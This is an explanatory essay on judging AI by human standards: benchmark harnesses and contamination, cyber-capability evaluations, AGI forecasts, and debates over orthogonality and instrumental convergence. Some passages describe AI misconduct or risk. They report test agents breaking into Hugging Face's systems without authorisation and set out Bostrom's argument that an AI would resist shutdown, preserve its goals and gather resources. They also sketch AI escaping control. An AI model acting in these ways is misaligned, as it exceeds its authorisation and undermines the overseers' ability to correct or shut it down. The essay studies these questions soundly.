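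Understanding how a system works can still help people predict when to trust it. A network that had only memorised a list of sums, for example, would fail on any new one. Millière and Rathkopf therefore want researchers to combine tests of behaviour with studies of what happens inside models, and to keep revising their ideas of which abilities a task requires. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) also questions the assumptions that models must reason in natural language and that tests made for humans are the right way to evaluate them.

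### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's tests, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to his grid puzzles. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

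A *harness* is the code around a model that gives it inputs, handles its outputs and manages its memory. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an AI agent built this way as "LLM + Harness". With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets too long.

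The scores also depended on how much reasoning effort Astra was set to use:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to none than with the standard harness and maximum effort. With the standard harness, it also scored lower on low effort than on none, which would be odd if that harness measured ability cleanly.

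OpenAI had already complained about ARC Prize's set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

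Both of Astra's scores measure the model together with a harness, because it can't play without one. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same minimal conditions, which it believes a future AGI should be able to cope with. It uses the other harness to measure how well a model does with the features its provider built for it.

The higher score seems to be better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The people who took the test had no notepads, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Testing a model without that memory is a little like testing a person with severe amnesia who has to rely on written notes. OpenAI's features are also general, so they don't tell the model how to play. The lower score is still useful for comparing companies or finding out how much Astra depends on OpenAI's software.

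TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, and that TNW published it too. The two scores shouldn't be compared directly, because only Sol's came from the standard harness. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

People can also overestimate human performance. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a player's score depends on how few moves they take. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, at launch, the standard was the second-best of ten first-time players. The formula squared the ratio of moves, so a system that took 100 moves where that player took 10 would get 1% for the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Assuming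 that a typical person would get 100% is the mistake that Buckner described.

### Scores that are too high

A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. According to The Decoder, in tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill evidently came from the people who built the harness, just as much of Deep Blue's skill came from the people who built it.

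Chollet makes a sensible distinction in his response to OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every user, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

Models can also succeed because they saw the answers in training. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and developers long used it to compare models' coding ability. The problems and their solutions were public, so they could easily end up in training data. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

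The same audit also found errors that lowered models' scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model could therefore get credit for an answer it remembered and lose credit for a correct solution it worked out, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

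### Making comparisons fair

Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer, as Pfungst did, still works because the animal can't read the answer from the person's face or posture. For language models, the equivalent is to use new problems whose solutions have never been published, preferably ones written after the model's training ended.

A second control is a version of the task that requires everything except the ability in question. Caicoya, Colell and colleagues (2021), in *Problem solving in European bison (Bison bonasus)*, hung up a barrel of food that the bison could reach only by pushing a tree stump under it and stepping onto the stump. In the control condition, they could reach the barrel directly. If a bison ignored the food even then, its failure with the stump would not be evidence about its problem-solving ability. Likewise, a tester can check that a language model can handle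 a test's format by asking it very easy questions in that format.

Testers should also change details that shouldn't matter. Kandula's use of the tyre made it less likely that he had only learned a habit with one cube. If a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes the names and numbers, it probably relied on something it had memorised. If it fails only with one particular wording of the question, the wording is more likely to be the cause.

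A fair comparison also requires giving humans and machines comparable preparation. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen re-examined an experiment in which people had seemed better than language models at handling sentences nested inside one another. The people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave the larger models a short prompt with some examples, they outperformed the people.

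Identical conditions are not always fair, though, since a chimpanzee and an elephant with the same stick face very different problems. Testers have to adapt the task to the species or system, but they can then keep adjusting it until they get the answer they want. To guard against this, they can report the versions that failed and try the final version on animals or problems that played no part in its design. For the elephants, that would mean giving cubes to a new group. A harness can be tested on new games, which is how the weakness in Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% was found.

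## Whether a human standard hides dangerous abilities in AI

Even a fair test can mislead people who use its score to answer the wrong question. Many people treat AGI as the point where AI becomes dangerous, so they want to know how close AI is to human intelligence. Critics of the human standard argue that this could make them miss a danger that comes earlier:

1. People watch for AI that matches humans at nearly everything.
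2. AI's abilities are uneven.
3. A model may therefore become dangerous in one field while it still fails ordinary human tests.
4. Anyone waiting for human-level AI gets the warning too late.

### A model that could hack a network but not play a game

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One test is a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. That post and a later one, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, give these results:

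| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

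ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. At least two people without special training had solved each game. GPT-5.5 mistook one of the games for the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In another game, it noticed that one control turned a container and a second dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container the right way before dipping it.

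Both of GPT-5.5's results call for some caution. ARC Prize's harness lowered the scores of a later OpenAI model and may have done the same to GPT-5.5. In AISI's simulation, the models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Other evidence also suggests that AI's abilities are uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In a note on the limits of this measure, METR (2026) reports that the tasks AI can do are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models process images poorly. The second step of the argument is therefore well supported, and so is the third for attacks on poorly defended networks.

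Someone who relied on ARC-AGI-3 would have received the warning a few months late. AISI published GPT-5.5's result in May 2026, but no model scored highly on the games until GPT-6 Astra did in September.

Astra itself is a weaker example of the problem, because it wasn't failing a human test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to reach the company's Critical level for cyber abilities. Two days later, ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, although with OpenAI's harness features it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the games' levels. ARC Prize explained that the games have fixed rules and goals, while its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

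ARC Prize had not declared AGI when OpenAI declared Astra's cyber abilities Critical. That is a good reason not to treat ARC Prize's verdict as a warning of dangerous abilities, and ARC Prize never offered it as one.

### A median forecast of 2050

The delay could be much longer with a stricter definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In a survey from April and May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when.

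The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts were quite uncertain about the date, and on the same assumption they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying their 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives a very rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

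The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial AI system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system also can't cost more than five times as much as the human labour.

A system that met this standard in every occupation but one would not be AGI. AI may therefore become dangerous through its strongest abilities while its weakest ones still delay the date of AGI. A model that could break into almost any computer would still fail the definition if it was a mediocre accountant, or if it cost ten times as much as a person. The forecast of 2050 is therefore compatible with OpenAI's announcement in 2026, and it is not a forecast of when AI will become dangerous.

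Some other definitions are easier to meet. FutureSearch, which compares researchers' forecasts, asks when AI could do *most* purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says a definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus is both too strict and too lenient. The definition includes robotics, so AI could help with scientific research long before it counts as AGI. But it doesn't require long independent projects or original scientific insight, so a model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

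### The AI effect

People who judge AI by a human standard may also change what counts as intelligence whenever machines achieve it, a tendency known as the *AI effect*. Recognising speech and reading printed text were once central problems in AI, but most people now consider them ordinary software. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand a system, they often regard it as "just computation".

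Whether an ability counts as intelligence has little to do with how dangerous it is. A program that shuts down a hospital's computers endangers patients even if it is "just computation". People who describe a machine's abilities that way may be right that they aren't intelligence, and Chollet would agree in the case of Deep Blue. But if people drop each ability from their idea of intelligence as soon as a machine has it, machines will never seem intelligent, however much they can do.

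ARC Prize also raises its standard, but openly. It says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it plans harder ones as AI improves. Tests made of tasks AI can't yet do help researchers see what it still lacks, but they are little help in judging the harm it could cause with what it can do. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article, says there is no AGI until AI has mastered every version of ARC-AGI, and perhaps not even then. If ARC Prize keeps making new versions, anyone who treats AGI as the warning sign could wait a very long time.

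### Machines that behave like organisms

*Modelling the Threat from AI*, by Ali Hossaini of King's College London, argues that even people who worry about superintelligence should be watching for *agency* instead. Hossaini thinks agency, the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, is the nearer danger. Living things have it, he says, because they have to capture energy, maintain themselves and reproduce, as bacteria did long before brains evolved.

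Hossaini thinks machines might also acquire agency before they have much intelligence. He cites research on bees, which can solve counting tasks by scanning objects in a particular flight pattern, without any concept of number. In 1998 researchers described a crude robot that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that if such a robot could also make its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm without being intelligent, as smallpox and zebra mussels have.

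Hossaini is clearly right that harm doesn't require intelligence in the ordinary sense, but his claim that the danger comes from biological agency is harder to accept. He says that viruses are inert outside cells, while bacteria are alive because they can process energy. By his own account, then, the smallpox virus killed enormous numbers of people without being an agent. Zebra mussels are a better example, since they feed and reproduce by themselves.

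It is also very uncertain whether machines could become agents in this way. Evolution needs copies that vary, and Hossaini says that, as far as anyone knows, computer viruses don't mutate spontaneously. He admits there is no framework for judging whether machines could evolve as organisms do. The history of life shows that simple organisms can look after themselves. However, a bacterium can build a copy of itself from chemicals around it, while a robot would need motors and computer chips from factories that people run.

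He also says it is well accepted that life regulates the Earth's temperature and gases for its own benefit. Scientists agree that life affects both, but whether it regulates them is much more controversial. The rest of his argument hardly depends on this claim.

Software could spread more easily than robots, because it can run on computers that other people power. Hossaini's proposal to regulate machines that take energy directly from their surroundings therefore wouldn't stop software from spreading. His other main proposal, to check computer networks for unusual uses of energy, might work better.

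Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, similarly distinguishes tools from systems that maintain themselves. He calls the idea of intelligence used in AI "anthropocentric" and "culture-bound". He also worries that describing programs in words meant for human minds makes it harder to notice when a tool becomes independent. But a tool can be dangerous without becoming independent, because somebody can use it to do harm.

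OpenAI plans for two kinds of harm from Astra's cyber abilities. Criminals could use the model to attack others, or the model could take harmful actions nobody authorised. The second kind has already happened with other OpenAI models. In July 2026, agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident supports Hossaini's claim that AI can be dangerous well below superintelligence. It doesn't support his view that AI must first come to resemble an organism, because the agents weren't reproducing or looking for energy.

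### When comparing AI with people makes sense

Human performance is the right standard for judging the risk that people lose their jobs, because an employer deciding whether to replace a translator with AI will compare the two. The Forecasting Research Institute reasonably includes cost in its definition, since a program that is slightly better than a lawyer but a hundred times more expensive will replace very few lawyers. But a government worried about jobs shouldn't wait until AI surpasses people in every occupation, because translators could lose their jobs decades before accountants do.

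METR's measure also compares AI with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the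 task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long GPT-5 could work, and its success varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, which involves other people and goals that a computer can't score. Even a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could do every job.

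In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, too few of which were long. After METR enlarged the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, METR needs tasks near that length. If a model succeeds at most of even the longest tasks, that length lies somewhere beyond them, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot.

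AISI had the same problem with its own cyber tasks. Only six took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could calculate a time horizon only by limiting how much text each model could process, because success rates without the limit were too high to give a figure.

Human time is still a meaningful measure for tasks longer than 16 hours, since a person can work on something for a week. But timing a week-long task means paying several experts to do a week's work each, and some may not finish. Testers therefore tend to rely on estimates for longer tasks. AISI, for instance, had timed people on only slightly more than a third of its tasks and had few human times for the longest ones.

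METR has since tried to extend the scale. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

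Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI, which he says show that it can handle only much shorter tasks in practice. He also says that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would suggest. Since METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work, at least part of this criticism seems right. A measure based on human time can therefore overstate AI's abilities as well as understate them.

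Comparing AI with people doesn't have to hide dangerous abilities. AISI's 20-hour estimate shows how serious the network attack is because it compares the models with human experts. The comparison covers one field, so a model's failures elsewhere can't hide the result. A date for AGI or an average over many abilities is much more likely to hide such a result.

### Thresholds based on abilities

Developers' own safety rules already judge some dangerous abilities separately. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber abilities if it meets either of two conditions:

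- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Neither condition mentions AGI or human-level intelligence. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI didn't need to decide whether Astra was generally intelligent before taking these steps.

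But OpenAI got this warning from the tests only after Astra already had, or nearly had, the abilities in question. A threshold based on abilities can stop people from ignoring an existing danger, but they can't use it to predict when the next one will arrive.

Anthropic has a different kind of threshold, for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The worry is that AI could help build better AI, which would help build still better AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy.

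AI looked much less impressive as a researcher in METR's other study that month. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Someone waiting for AI to do everything a human researcher does would conclude that this was still some way off. Yet AI may already have been doubling the speed of progress at a leading company. This is perhaps the best example of how a human standard could delay a warning, and of a threshold that could prevent the delay.

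Tests of one ability can also fail to reveal a danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing ways to exploit security flaws. Many of the tests that people first used to compare the two models didn't show this clearly. This was because the tests were so easy that both models were already close to the maximum score, not because of the human standard.

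If the human standard does make people underestimate danger, it probably does so more in public debate than in these formal assessments. But the evidence for an effect on public debate is a few examples, such as the newsletter's view of AGI, and they can't show what most people believe or why.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives some indirect evidence, at least about experts. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts put the probability of level 8 or higher at 70%, although their median date for AGI was 2050. They evidently didn't think AI had to reach AGI before it could transform society. Among people who took both this survey and an earlier one, the public's average level was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts. But the scale measures importance rather than danger, and the public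 may have expected less for reasons unrelated to AGI.

Researchers could test this directly by telling one group of people about the 2050 forecast, a second about Astra's Critical rating, and a third about neither, then asking all three how soon AI could cause serious harm. The third group would show what people already believed. If people who heard the forecast gave much later dates than the third group, the human standard would be misleading them about the danger.

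## Whether human motives are wrongly read into AI

An AI system that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous if criminals get hold of it. Whether it would be dangerous on its own depends on what it would do with that ability. People who worry about this often picture a machine that craves power or resents its makers. Critics reply that these are human motives, which nobody has good reason to expect in a computer program.

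### Elephants and jet planes

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The mistake is understandable, because intelligence helped human ancestors gain rank and have more children. But intelligence is only a means to an end, and they think it doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve one.

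Elephants provide some evidence that the drive to dominate doesn't come from intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Females are presumably about as intelligent as males, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone has more to do with it.

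The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument a year earlier in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He compares the fear of a robot takeover to a fear that jet planes will swoop down and seize cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals because natural selection is a competition. In his view, engineers could just as easily build something like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

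Pinker also discusses the fear that an AI might follow its instructions too literally. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. He thinks such stories are self-refuting. They assume that designers brilliant enough to build an almost all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume that a machine clever enough to rearrange matter would fail to see what people meant. He says that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

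This argument answers the worry that a machine will misunderstand its instructions, but a machine can understand an instruction without being guided by it. A tax lawyer may know what a law was meant to achieve and still help a client exploit its wording. An AI could likewise know that nobody wanted the town flooded and flood it anyway, if its training had left it aiming only at the water level.

### Yudkowsky's bug-eyed monster

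Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for about two decades that AI could destroy humanity, yet he opened an early chapter (Yudkowsky 2006, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008) with a section warning against anthropomorphism. If fear of AI came from imagining it as human, the people who fear it most should be the most prone to anthropomorphism.

He first explains why people are so alike. Suppose a useful organ depends on ten genes, and half the population has each gene. Only about one in 1,024 individuals would then have all ten. Complex organs can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has the necessary parts. This also applies to the machinery of the brain. So people everywhere share the same basic emotions, and they can predict each other fairly well by imagining themselves in each other's place.

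This method goes wrong with minds designed differently from ours. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky doubts that the artist asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. He imagines the artist defending the picture by saying that the alien would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it. This defence still assumes that the alien has a human preference, because an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin.

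People read human traits into other minds even when they believe those minds are different. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. When they retold stories about God, they still tended to describe him as in one place and doing one thing at a time. A second group read the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole Earth. They made the same mistake, though less often.

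Yudkowsky thinks that two AI designs could have less in common than a person and a petunia. In his post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he says that people should therefore resist claiming that all minds do something, or that none do. This advice counts against being sure either that a superintelligent machine would want to rule people or that it wouldn't.

However, we can infer little about the minds people will build from the variety of minds that are possible. Most possible mixtures of chemicals would make a person ill, but soup is usually safe to eat. To know whether an AI is likely to have dangerous goals, we need to know how its developers made it.

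### Wanting resources without a drive for power

Bostrom gave the standard statement of the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any *final goal*, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach goals. A superintelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi.

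He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would value kindness, curiosity or humility just because people associate these with wisdom.

So far, Bostrom agrees with Zador, LeCun and Pinker that being intelligent doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone. His second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, explains why it might try to gain power regardless. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue them:

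- continuing to exist, since an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around
- keeping its present goal, since a future self with a different goal would stop working towards this one
- better reasoning and better technology
- more resources, such as energy, materials and computers

A machine that calculates pi has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because it would calculate fewer digits if it were off. It could also seek more computers without being greedy. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" here because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. Nobody has a drive to fill in tax returns, he points out, but most people have good reasons to.

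An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it calculates a 99.9% chance that it has done so. Another check would raise this to 99.99%. Each further check adds less, but if checking has no drawback under the machine's goals, it has a reason to continue and to acquire more resources for checking. This depends on the machine trying to make success as likely as possible. A machine designed to stop at 99.9% would have no reason to continue.

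Bostrom also limits his thesis to predicting what many agents will find useful, not what a particular agent will do. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort, especially for an agent with poor technology or powerful rivals. Intelligence isn't always useful either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims around until it finds a rock to settle on, then digests part of its own brain.

### Where the two sides part

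Neither side thinks intelligence brings a wish to dominate. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's argument, also agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but the two sides disagree about what happens next.

Zador and LeCun argue that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world. This is a good argument if an AI would take over only because it wanted control for its own sake. It doesn't answer Bostrom, who thinks an AI might seek control as a means to something else. For example, a farmer can drain a marsh to grow crops without wanting to dominate the frogs that live there.

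The two sides also disagree about how well people can choose an AI's goals. Zador and LeCun say that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", and mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. But developers can't write such a law into a modern AI system and rely on the system to follow it. Bostrom accepts that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build one that values only the digits of pi.

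Finally, Pinker doubts that an AI could gain much power. He regards intelligence as a collection of tools for particular problems, and points out that an AI can't make itself faster chips without factories, energy and materials from all over the world. The point about factories is still a good one, but he also relied on the AI of 2018, when a captioning program could describe an impending plane crash as a plane parked on the tarmac. He called such systems idiot savants that could hardly do anything they weren't set up to do, which is much harder to say of today's models.

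Bostrom's argument shows that a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is possible, but not that it is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. This is a fair criticism of some uses of the thesis, though Bostrom himself says that his claim is about what is logically possible. The thesis still answers anyone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be good, but a forecast of danger needs separate evidence about how developers train AI and what goals it ends up with.

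### Müller and Cannon: one word, two meanings

A feather is light, and what is light can't be dark, so a feather can't be dark. The argument fails because "light" changes its meaning halfway through. According to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the standard argument for fearing AI makes the same mistake with the word "intelligence". They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

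1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity.

They think the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, since Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain. The second premise is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense, but say that the two can't then be combined. If the word has the same meaning throughout, they think one of the premises fails:

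| Meaning used throughout | Premise 1: beyond human control | Premise 2: any goals |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | True | Doubtful |
| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful | True |

People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. If intelligence is general, a machine that surpassed people at nearly everything should be able to do this too. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a strange way to live, and presumably the machine could as well.

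Excellent chess programs threaten nobody, which is a problem for the case for AI risk if intelligence is instrumental. A chess program deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that its opponent has weaknesses outside the game. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved Go program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

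### Thinking about ethics without caring about it

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could think about ethics as well as anyone. It could understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and predict what a moral philosopher would say about it. But it would have no reason to act on this unless it cared about the commandments.

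A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips could also reflect on that goal and consider switching to protecting ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine offers to create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the first machine adopts the new goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first machine refuses. The first machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

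I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", which Müller and Cannon quote, requires a machine good at designing better machines, and nothing in Häggström's account prevents a paperclip maximiser from being good at this. So a mind that can think about anything but chooses what to do by a fixed goal could fit both premises. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary is then between what the machine can consider and what motivates it, which seems a reasonable place to draw it.

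They could still be right if understanding ethics were enough to make a machine ethical. Häggström says this would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 12.5%. Even if all three were true, the moral truth might not favour humans. If it were that we should create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace people with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

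Bostrom had already answered part of the objection in 2012. He says that even if moral facts would motivate any fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp those facts fully. Such a machine would not be fully rational in the philosopher's sense, but it would be just as dangerous.

When Cannon posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, commenters raised other objections, which appear in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One was that people with general intelligence have had goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and killing whole peoples, and some have pursued them for decades. This is good evidence that being able to reflect doesn't guarantee decent goals. Another commenter pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape human control, while the first premise is that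 it *would*. The authors replied that they meant the stronger claim, but that the argument perhaps didn't need it.

Their objection therefore exposes an assumption in some versions of the argument for existential risk, but it doesn't refute the argument. Häggström's paperclip machine keeps its goal because it started with a clear, fixed final goal. He admits that his defence is partly circular here. People often don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any, and an AI might be similar. Its goals could then change over time. But as one of the LessWrong commenters noted, the assumption that they would change toward greater ethical insight is also questionable.

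Müller and Cannon also rely on a comparison with people when they expect a superintelligence to reconsider its goals. People may reconsider theirs partly because evolution gave them many conflicting desires. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's warning should be as cautious about attributing human moral growth to a machine as about attributing ambition to it.

### Machines trained on human writing

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote before modern language models existed. Bostrom thought that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models are not copies of brains, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so the comparison with an alien insect may no longer be apt.

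In 2026 researchers at Anthropic described the persona selection model. To predict human writing, a language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant that users talk to. If this is right, training a model to behave a certain way also changes what kind of character it plays.

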